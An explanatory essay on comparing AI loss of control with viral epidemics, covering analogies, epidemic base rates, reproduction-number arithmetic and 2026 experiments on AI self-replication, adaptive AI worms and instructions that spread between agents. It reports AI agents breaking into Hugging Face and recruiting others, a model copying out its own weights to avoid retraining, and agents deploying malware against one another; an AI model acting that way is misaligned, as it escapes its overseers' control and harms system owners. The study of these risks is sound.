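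On this account, the number of similarities matters very little. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a shared system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike, so the physical differences between a virus and an AI system don't invalidate the comparison. Irrelevant similarities don't support it either, however many there are. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

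Even a good analogy doesn't supply a probability. "Plausible" can mean that an idea deserves investigation, or that we should believe it to some degree, and many analogies establish only the first. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formula. A comparison with viruses may therefore persuade someone to take loss of control seriously, but she can't use it to decide whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

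### A virus has no malice

The advertising executive Rory Sutherland, writing for Edge in 2015, argued that people are bad at spotting what to fear. For most of evolutionary history, the obvious avoidable threats were about our own size and wanted to hurt us. People didn't worry about germs because they didn't know germs existed. Sutherland therefore expects us to look for villains in technology and miss dangers that have no intentions. He fears "cock-ups more than conspiracies" and thinks deliberately evil machines are a remote threat.

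Viruses have no will but can still kill people, which answers the claim that AI can't be dangerous because machines have no will. Smallpox killed people in the same way whether or not anyone meant it to. In 1763, the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox using blankets. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that it is unclear how many of the hundred who died in the Ohio Country that year were victims of the plot and how many caught the disease in some other outbreak.

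The argument is strong because it uses the virus as a counterexample. A single virus refutes the claim that only something with hostile intentions can kill millions of people, however little the virus resembles a computer. The comparison also avoids the habit of treating software as a person. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) cites work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight categories of this habit.

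But the virus example only shows that something can be dangerous without malice. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since harmless things such as spreadsheets also lack malice. A virus is dangerous because it copies itself inside bodies, damages those bodies in the process, and evolves, so that the variants that spread best become the most common. Lacking malice doesn't mean an AI system has this mechanism, so someone who thinks it is dangerous has to supply another one.

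The usual argument for expecting AI systems to run amok is that many different goals favour staying in operation and gaining resources. This argument applies only to systems that choose actions for their expected results, which viruses don't do. A virus may come to evade the immune system, but only because the variants that failed to do so died out. An AI agent might work out how to evade a monitor in an afternoon, even if it had never encountered one before.

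The comparison shows that malice is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that planning is unnecessary for the kind of loss of control that worries most researchers. A system as mindless as a virus would be more like an ordinary computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and people have decades of experience with worms.

Sutherland's essay contains a better biological comparison for mindless harm. He asks what the technological equivalent of potato blight might be, meaning a problem with something people adopted so quickly and widely that they learn of the risk only when it is sudden and immense. One disease can ruin everyone who depends on the same crop, and one flaw could similarly affect thousands of companies on the same day if they all ran the same model. This could happen even if the model had no goals of its own, and the companies might find it hard to switch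 off a model they no longer knew how to work without.

### Steady doubling and late warnings

Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, objects to most comparisons between disease and AI. But in the discussion below the essay he accepts one of them, saying that AI is worrying because its progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early. Karl von Wendt, a German science-fiction author with a doctorate on AI, made a similar point in a 2024 interview with Reinhard Heil, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"). He feared that the critical phase could begin within the decade, and wanted people to prepare even if he was wrong, to avoid another nasty surprise like COVID-19.

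The argument depends on how quickly repeated doubling adds up. If nothing slows it down, a disease that doubles every week and has reached 1% of a population will reach all of it in less than seven weeks. Anyone who waits until 10% have caught it has used half of that time, and may still think the problem is small. A response that also takes weeks to organise will come too late.

Part of this applies to AI. Abilities have grown fast, and Todd's scoring suggests that most forecasters underestimated the growth. Fast growth also makes some disagreements matter less than they seem to. Suppose, as an invented example, that a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, and that loss of control becomes possible at some unknown level. If that level is ten times today's, AI will reach it in about 13 months. If it is a hundred times today's, AI will reach it in about 27 months. Two people whose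 estimates of the dangerous level differ tenfold would therefore differ by only about a year on when AI will reach it.

The comparison is weak because it assumes that danger lies somewhere on that curve. In an epidemic, each infection causes others, and officials who count cases are measuring the harm they want to prevent. In AI, people have watched test scores, computing power and revenue double. None of these measures how many systems have escaped control, and nobody knows how to convert them into such a count. Someone could correctly predict that abilities will double again by spring without knowing whether that brings a loss of control closer.

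"Act early" is also incomplete advice, because most outbreaks don't become catastrophes. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, at least 108 of which killed fewer than 10,000 people. A government that treated every small outbreak as the start of a pandemic would spend a lot on false alarms. That might still be right if early action is cheap and a missed pandemic is ruinous, but deciding this requires weighing the expense against the harm, as well as knowing the doubling curve.

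The comparisons still support the modest point that if we wait until the evidence of danger is obvious to everyone, the easy responses may no longer work. OpenAI could probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in just by stopping its test in June 2026.

### Hard to remove

Von Wendt defines an uncontrollable AI as one that can make decisions automatically and can thwart or get around everything we do to correct or prevent them. He says we might be unable to stop it because it is more intelligent than we are, or because it has spread through our technical infrastructure like a virus and we can no longer remove it. Joe Carlsmith has likewise compared AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder and harder to contain once it is out.

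Von Wendt's second reason doesn't require superintelligence. Viruses are hard to eradicate because a few remaining hosts can restart an outbreak. People have so far eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. Marani and colleagues had to leave HIV and malaria out of their record because those epidemics had never ended.

The same relationship could hold for software. If copies of a system run on thousands of computers and any copy can make more, a clean-up that finds 99% of them may achieve very little. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in July 2026, when its first clean-up stopped the agents' messages only briefly.

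Unlike a biological virus, software needs chips and electricity, and people own both. The owner of an infected computer can switch it off, erase it and restore it from a backup, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. A company can also lock away a model, as OpenAI did after the break-in, whereas a virus has no master copy. Locking a model away would not contain it if its files were already on other people's machines.

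Removing the software requires owners to know that their machines are infected and to be willing to turn them off. A hospital or a power company might be unwilling if the system had become mixed up with software that the organization needs every minute. Capable software could also detect the clean-up and move before people reach it, which no virus can do. Whether it would survive depends on how fast copies spread compared with how fast people remove them. Comparing those rates requires measurements, which an analogy can't provide.

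### Which differences matter?

Manheim mainly argues that the differences between disease and AI outweigh the similarities, and that most of these differences make AI seem more dangerous. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences over a very long time. AI could also do damage through computers, courts, markets and governments, few of which evolved or were built to withstand attack.

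He adds that health systems have trillions of dollars, well-tested ways of limiting outbreaks, and compulsory reporting of many diseases. He estimated in 2024 that at most a few thousand people were working on managing AI risks, with a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Some of this is now out of date. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

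One reader argued that people don't understand disease well, because the answer to most practical questions in immunology is "it depends", often on things nobody knows. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have accepted methods for finding out, such as laboratory tests followed by trials, even if these are expensive. He said nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment is a poor test of whether it could later be misused.

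Manheim says less about the differences that favour AI. Some of the main ones on both sides are:

| | Pathogen | AI system | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Does not plan or anticipate what people will do | May plan, and may model the people trying to stop it | AI |
| Defences | Immune systems, vaccines, centuries of experience | Recent and largely untested | AI |
| Demand | Hardly anyone wants more of it | Businesses and governments pay to spread it | AI |
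| Requirements | Living hosts, which nobody can switch off | Hardware and power, which people own | Pathogen |
| Origin | Usually arrives from animals without warning | A company decides to build it | Pathogen |
| Records | Infections can go unnoticed for weeks | Computers can log what a system does | Pathogen, if the logs are honest |

Judging the comparison by which column of this table has more entries would be a mistake, because a difference between a virus and an AI system can undermine one argument and be irrelevant to another. Another reader made this point to Manheim by asking whether the two of them were more alike or more different overall. The answer depends on the purpose of the question. They are nearly identical in a discussion of human anatomy, and perhaps very different in a discussion of films.

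Bartha's tests imply the same. Who owns the hardware matters a great deal to whether people could remove an AI system, but it has no bearing on whether something needs malice to cause harm. Because a virus can't plan, epidemics can't show how an AI system would respond to a clean-up, though this doesn't weaken the point about acting early.

Manheim accepted that a more cautious title might have been better, but he stood by the warning. He said that actual people, unlike ideal reasoners, don't keep the points separate, and go from "AI is like a virus in one way" to "AI needs the same rules as pathogens". He strongly opposes claims of that kind.

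### What the record of epidemics can tell forecasters

For forecasting, pandemics are most useful as a contrast to loss of control. Marani and colleagues could estimate how often extreme epidemics occur because they had more than three centuries of cases. They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population, and then asked how quickly epidemics become rarer as intensity increases.

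The answer was surprisingly slowly. For the more intense epidemics, the chance that one exceeds an intensity *i* is roughly proportional to

i^−0.71.

An epidemic that is at least ten times as intense is therefore about a fifth as likely. The same curve fitted plague, influenza and the other diseases together, across nearly four orders of magnitude. This makes the record valuable, because the many moderate epidemics provide information about the few extreme ones.

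Combining the curve with the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019 gives the average wait for an event of each size. The last column uses the formula that Marani and colleagues apply to the middle row, for a lifetime of 100 years and a constant risk:

| Event at least as intense as | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average wait | Chance in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% |
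| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% |
| The influenza of 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% |

The study's headline figure of 38% for a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" refers to a much deadlier event than the one people lived through. Marani and colleagues chose the multiple of eight because modelling suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without lockdowns and other measures. They also warn that new diseases have been emerging more often. If the rate tripled, the 38% would become 76%.

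Even with this much evidence, the estimates are far from exact. The yearly chance of an epidemic like that of 1918 has varied between 0.27% and 1.9% since 1600, because the number of new outbreaks has risen and fallen. A standard method that ignores these changes gives a wait of 235 years for such an epidemic, instead of 400. Marani and colleagues had no death counts for 105 of the 395 epidemics and assumed that those epidemics were small. They also excluded data from after 1945 when fitting the curve, because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end.

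Still, 235 and 400 years differ by less than a factor of two. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI gave estimates that differed by a factor of about a million. More care would not have brought them as close together as the epidemiologists, because they had no list of past cases to check their estimates against.

We also can't use the epidemic record to estimate the risk of human extinction. Extending the curve far beyond the data would imply that an epidemic severe enough to kill everyone within a year occurs about once every 16,000 years. That is hard to reconcile with our species having survived for roughly 300,000 years, even allowing for sparser populations in the past. Neither extinction by AI nor extinction by disease therefore has a usable base rate, though disease forecasters at least know a good deal about smaller epidemics.

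### Pathogens without a record

A virus that has never infected anyone has no record of its own, but the contrast with AI still holds because the virus belongs to a class that has one, just as a new driver does. Marani and colleagues' curve fits many diseases regardless of their details, so forecasters can use it for the next disease without knowing what it will be.

A pathogen's own history can even be a worse guide to its next outbreak than the history of epidemics in general. *Pandemic* (Nuzzo, 2016) describes how Ebola and Zika stunned experienced public health officials. Both viruses were already known, and experts had thought they caused only limited outbreaks. Someone who knew only about past Ebola outbreaks would have been more surprised than someone who knew how widely epidemics vary. Likewise, the AI incidents so far, all of them containable, may be a poor guide to future ones.

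Past outbreaks stop being a useful reference class once a person designs the pathogen. The outbreaks in Marani and colleagues' record started naturally or by ordinary accident, whereas an engineered virus would have whatever properties its maker wanted and could achieve. There have also been hardly any deliberate attacks to learn from. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, only one fatal bioterrorist attack has occurred since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

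Forecasters of engineered pandemics therefore have to reason as forecasters of loss of control do, from what someone could do, what they might want and what stands in their way. They also have the same trouble with experts. Second Thoughts reports that many of the people who know most about biological weapons work in laboratories and government agencies and don't write about them publicly. Advocacy groups write about them instead, and their incentives favour the worst case. For forecasting, it is thus better to divide hazards by whether they belong to a well-recorded class, which separates natural pandemics from engineered ones.

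AI incidents might become such a class, since companies have begun to disclose them and somebody could plot their cost against their frequency. Suppose that incidents costing at least $1 million happened 100 times a year, a hypothetical figure. If their frequency fell with cost as slowly as the frequency of epidemics falls with severity (an exponent of −0.71), incidents costing at least $1 billion would happen about three times every four years. With an exponent of −1.5, they would happen about once in 300 years. The forecast depends almost entirely on this exponent, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

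Even if researchers measured an exponent for AI systems, it might not hold for long. Epidemiologists can pool three centuries of cases because their curve seems to have kept its shape over that time. But AI systems change substantially within a year, so a curve fitted to the agents of 2026 might be a poor fit for those of 2028.

### Catalogues of precedents

People who worry about superintelligence have another way to make up for the missing record, which is to collect precedents from many different fields. Their lists include:

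- Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires with small forces;
- Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected the emperors and once auctioned off the throne;
- Soviet factories that met their quotas by making nails that nobody could use;
- a faulty trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012;
- fungi that make an ant climb to a good place for spreading spores before they kill it;
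- the first microbes to release oxygen, which was poisonous to most of the life around them.

Such a list is a good answer to the claim that worries about AI have no basis in experience. Hired protectors have taken power, and automated systems have done ruinous damage while their operators watched. Several independent analogies also support the conclusion better than one would.

These precedents mostly support different conclusions. Pizarro's conquest suggests that a small group with better planning can defeat a large society, the nail example suggests that a badly chosen target leads to absurd results, and Knight Capital suggests that machines can act faster than their supervisors can respond. A catastrophic loss of control might require all three at once, so even thirty examples of one would not strengthen the evidence for the other two.

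A catalogue of disasters also can't show how often disasters happen, because it includes only cases that ended badly. Suppose that 20 of the 200 palace guards in history turned on their rulers. A list of those 20 would look alarming, but a ruler would also need to know about the other 180 to judge the risk. Marani and colleagues tried to count small epidemics as well as catastrophic ones.

Some critics want people to stop relying on AI analogies almost entirely. They complain that speakers choose comparisons for the picture they create. Ajeya Cotra, for example, once compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Someone could instead compare it to raising a golden retriever puppy, which nearly always turns out well. Both comparisons show what is possible, but not which animal a trained model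 resembles. Listeners may still come away feeling that they understand how AI behaves.

These critics accept the use of analogies to explain or illustrate an idea. They also accept analogies as members of a reference class, if someone has searched for all the relevant cases and not just the frightening ones. For any other purpose, they want direct arguments about how AI systems work.

One reply is that direct arguments also rely on comparisons, because nobody has a good theory of how future AI systems will behave. Someone who expects later models to be as helpful as today's because current trends point that way is drawing an analogy from today's models to later ones. Today's models are probably a closer comparison than chimpanzees, but the analogy could still fail if later systems differ in some way that matters.

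Bartha's tests offer a reasonable compromise because they force the speaker to state the connection. Once von Wendt's comparison is restated as "a system is hard to remove if any surviving copy can restore the rest", engineers can investigate the claim without mentioning viruses again. The comparison with the retriever and the chimpanzee does less well on these tests. Adult chimpanzees are dangerous partly because nobody has bred them for tameness, whereas people have bred dogs for it over thousands of years. Researchers can therefore usefully study how closely training a model resembles breeding a dog.

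### How metaphors steer policy

Comparisons can influence people even when nobody offers them as arguments. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI, sorted by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how we relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. They include a brain, an alien, a slave, the new electricity and a blurry picture of the web. The list doesn't include a virus or a pandemic, though "organism" and "toxin" come close. Maas doesn't claim the list is complete, but the omission suggests that disease was not a standard image of AI in 2023.

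Maas describes a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect people's views on responding to crime. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most people in the virus group still preferred law enforcement, but by a smaller majority.

Metaphors may matter more in law, where judges often decide new cases by comparing them to old ones. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different implications for whether they are legal. Maas suggests asking what a metaphor emphasises, what it leaves out, which others were available, and what policies each would favour, rather than looking for one correct metaphor.

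The virus metaphor draws attention to spread, containment and early detection. It leaves out the companies that decide to build AI systems and the customers who pay to use them, since viruses have neither. Stork similarly complains that talk of machines taking over excuses the people in charge. A public that thinks of AI as a disease might put all its effort into catching outbreaks and forget that it could also regulate the companies that build AI.

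Treating AI as a product would correct that, but Maas points out that product safety rules may miss risks that arise while a system is still in development. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an internal test.

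## Could an AI system spread and persist as a virus does?

Computer programs have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, and an AI system could in principle spread the same way. It would get out of control if its copies multiplied faster than people removed them. Researchers have tested many of the abilities this would require, and the results changed a great deal during 2026.

### Von Neumann's machine and Morris's worm

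In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine carries a description that it uses twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it and gives the new machine the copy. Because the description is copied separately, it doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on for ever. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

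A program can spread more easily, because any computer can copy a file. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. He didn't intend it to do damage, and it usually didn't install itself on a computer where a copy was already running. But administrators could have kept it out by faking a running copy, so Morris programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven.

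One in seven was far too often, because a computer that the worm reached, say, 70 times would end up running about ten extra copies. Thousands of machines became very slow or stopped. Morris and a friend sent a message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* counts the worm among the disasters that made the need for security norms and laws obvious.

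The worm had no goals and couldn't plan. Morris had written every line of it and still misjudged how fast it would copy itself.

### The reproduction number

Suppose that each copy of a program makes an average of 0.3 new copies a day, and that people remove copies at a rate of 0.25 a day. A copy then lasts 1 / 0.25 = 4 days on average and makes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 new copies in that time. This figure is the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that each existing one produces before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same number for cases of a disease. In general,

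R = copying rate / removal rate.

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the example it grows at a rate of 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 a day, so it doubles in about 14 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.05). If people raise the removal rate to 0.35, R falls to 0.86 and the program dies out. Starting from 1,000 copies, with the copying rate fixed at 0.3:

| Removal rate per day | R | Trend | Copies after 90 days |
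|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.50 | Doubles every 7 days | 8.1 million |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | Doubles every 14 days | 90,000 |
| 0.29 | 1.03 | Doubles every 69 days | 2,500 |
| 0.31 | 0.97 | Halves every 69 days | 400 |
| 0.35 | 0.86 | Halves every 14 days | 11 |

Growth depends on the difference between the copying rate and the removal rate. When the two are nearly equal, a small error in either is large relative to that difference. Suppose a forecaster knows that the removal rate is 0.25, but her estimate of the copying rate could be 10% too high or too low. The doubling time could then be anywhere from 9 to 35 days. If the removal rate were only 0.05, the same error would give a range of 2.5 to 3.2 days.

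Luck also matters while there are few copies. If copying and removal happen at random with R at 1.2, a single copy and all its descendants have an 83% chance of dying out, while a group of ten and all their descendants have a 16% chance. Several escapes that died out would therefore be weak evidence that the next one would too.

### Where the model fails

The formula treats both rates as fixed, but even an ordinary worm's rates change as it runs out of machines with the flaw it exploits and as owners install patches. An AI system might change the rates itself. After a patch, its copies could look for another flaw. They could also limit their activity for a month to avoid detection, which would reduce their copying rate but might reduce the removal rate even more.

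People can adapt too, by disconnecting networks or finding a weakness that all the copies share. If every copy ran the same model and left the same trace, defenders who learned to recognise that trace might remove most of the copies in a day. An estimate of R from the first week could therefore be much too high or much too low by the fourth.

### What each copy would need

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. This takes more than an ordinary worm needs:

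- its own files, above all the model's weights (the learned values that make it work), which can fill over a hundred gigabytes;
- computing power, usually on the specialised chips called GPUs;
- money, or stolen machines and passwords in place of it;
- some way to avoid removal for long enough to make another copy.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that agents built on two openly available models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In a follow-up, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters. The agents already had access to the machines they needed, so the task was closer to installing software than to escaping.

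Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute broke self-replication into parts and built RepliBench to test them. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover getting resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up on new computers and staying there. In 2025 they tested five frontier models and found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. That is a fairly low standard, since a model that succeeds on 7% of tries would meet it.

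METR's analysis of "rogue replication", published in November 2024, treated agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The leading companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy no longer makes replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that doesn't delay a release. Meanwhile, models' scores on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

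### Breaking in and copying in one run

Earlier tests had either given the agent access to the second computer or studied hacking separately. Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, tested hacking and copying together. They told an agent to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there. The server had one easily exploited flaw and no additional defences.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
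|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not stated | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Their scores measure how well they did this work, not whether they could escape from the companies that run them. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The table also leaves out runs in which a model refused the task, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 77 of 124.

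The researchers then started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

The reproduction number, R, depends on both the success rate and how many attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it. If 33% of attempts succeed, a copy must make more than about three for R to exceed 1. At 6%, it must make 17. An attempt took Air and colleagues' agents about an hour at most, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If detection always led to removal, and was equally likely on any day, the removal rate would be about 0.07 per day. A copy would then have to reproduce only about once a fortnight to keep the population growing.

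That calculation assumes a steady supply of suitable targets, which probably doesn't exist. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that have powerful enough GPUs, are reachable and are easy to break into. Their agents didn't have to search for servers, because the prompt named the target. An intruder that moves 119 gigabytes and keeps a GPU busy may also be noticed sooner than an ordinary hacker.

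The experiment also shows why testing the stages separately can mislead. Air and colleagues recorded nine successive steps for Qwen3.5-122B. On average across the steps, 85% of the runs that reached a step completed it, but only 19% of all runs completed all nine. Huang and colleagues estimate replication ability by combining success rates on sub-tasks, such as finding the weights and copying files between machines. A simple average of such rates would make a model look much closer to replicating than it is.

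### A worm that reasons about its targets

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of spread so far. The researchers built a worm that uses an openly available language model to work out a separate attack on each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices.

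On average, the worm took administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. In two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Individual break-in attempts succeeded 44% of the time and failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The worm still spread because new copies later attacked the machines that had resisted earlier ones.

WannaCry, an ordinary worm, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. It relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching them stopped it. Guan and colleagues' worm was much slower, but it could switch to a different weakness. It also read published warnings and used them to break into machines through flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It sometimes rewrote its own code when an attempt failed. Estimates that assume a fixed copying rate leave out this sort of change.

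The number of infected machines rose in a straight line at first, then levelled off as the worm ran short of easy targets. This differs from the textbook curve, but a network of 33 machines is probably too small to show what would happen on a large one.

Most of the conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or any active defence. The worm's model also ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, which may have made the worm spread faster than it could have on captured machines. In a separate test, it set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm had one disadvantage, which was that Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

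*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary measures still cut off such a worm's routes. Defenders can divide up a network, cancel stolen passwords, isolate infected machines and install patches. If they act quickly, R could fall below 1 however well the worm reasons. Nobody has measured R on a network where defenders were taking these measures.

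### Small models on cheap devices

The most common objection is that AI models are too large to spread like a virus. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos currently can't feasibly replicate itself because it needs so much computing power.

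In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, working for Anthropic, asked whether small models could spread across smart ovens, television boxes and similar devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), they also linked 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them.

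The linked boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, writing a plan of about 750 words takes about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a system might be slow, taking days to double in size, but it would have no central point that anyone could shut off. Even at five days per doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration, 15 devices would become a million in under three months if nobody removed any.

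They also tested spread directly, and a larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials. These figures are an upper bound because the researchers had removed some of the security that would normally hinder the model. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, so no model was yet both small enough and capable enough.

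Saxton ran a more modest test at home, using a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights. He gave it a list of three devices, and it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. A model that unreliable would be a poor replicator, but Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

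### Would a system try?

The experiments so far mostly measure agents' ability to spread rather than their propensity to do so, because the researchers told them to spread. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training.

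Conflict between agents can also lead to self-copying programs. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same software with incompatible goals and used self-replicating malware against one another. The agents spread malware rather than copies of themselves, but nobody had asked them to use malware.

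Whether an AI system is inclined to spread on its own hardly matters if someone releases it with instructions to spread. Further training can stop a downloadable model from refusing such instructions. In the near future, an AI worm seems more likely to start with a deliberate release, and its maker might then lose control of it, as Robert Morris did with his worm in 1988.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies relevant to loss of control. They rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies that dealt with it had conflicting results. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it misses the sharp rise in success rates since then.

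Their more general complaint, that none of the 19 studies showed convincingly that its results would hold in real use, still applies to the experiments of 2026, which relied on planted flaws and missing defences. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever show this for the most dangerous abilities. For example, finding out for certain whether a worm would spread across the internet would require releasing it there.

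### Instructions that spread between agents

A harmful message can also spread among AI agents without any model being copied. Agents read emails, documents and one another's messages, and they sometimes treat what they read as an instruction. If a message leads an agent to do something harmful and to forward the message, it can spread from agent to agent. Guan and colleagues mention an earlier demonstration in which such a message spread between AI email assistants.

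In this kind of spread, a few lines of text pass from agent to agent while the models stay where they are and work as usual. This avoids most of the obstacles to copying a model. The text needs no GPU and creates no suspicious traffic, because its victims supply the computing power. *AgentWorm* (2026) studies messages that get an agent to save them in its standing instructions, so they survive a restart. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that earlier examples each worked on only one kind of agent software, and examines how such text could spread from one kind to another.

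The reproduction number, R, applies here too. Suppose an affected agent passes the message to 20 others before its owner notices. If 4% of them act on it, R is 0.8 and the outbreak fades, but at 6% R is 1.2 and it grows. A model update that slightly changed how readily agents act on such messages could therefore start or end an outbreak. The message may also change as it spreads, because agents tend to reword what they pass on. Most changes would probably spoil it, but a version that persuaded more agents would spread further, as a fitter variant of a virus does.

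*Personality self-replicators* describes something in between. Some agents, such as those built with the OpenClaw software, consist of a few text files that define their character and memory, plus a connection to a model that runs elsewhere. They can reproduce by copying these files. The essay compares the possible harm to that of computer viruses and doesn't present it as a likely threat to humanity's existence, but warns that evolution could quickly make it worse.

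The main weakness of both is that they depend on somebody else's model. A company that supplies the model can look for the pattern and refuse to serve the affected agents. This works less well when the agents run on downloaded models, and the company has to notice the problem first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 recruited hundreds of others through messages alone, on OpenAI's own computers.

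### Amodei's forecast and the replies

That incident prompted the best-known forecast about AI spreading out of control. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that AI agents might be that capable in 6 to 12 months and could then take over the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled together. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and argued that AI companies should therefore slow down.

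Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that several security experts were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called such a takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. This variety protects against a worm that uses only one method of attack, but less well against one that adapts. Guan and colleagues' worm spread across several operating systems, though only on machines with known weaknesses.

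A swarm also wouldn't have to capture everything, because many networks, though varied, depend on the same few suppliers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough to have a global impact. ABC News reports that in 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

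Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called an AI swarm's need for computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but every decision by an AI swarm takes computation. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses a downloaded one, somebody has to pay for the hardware.

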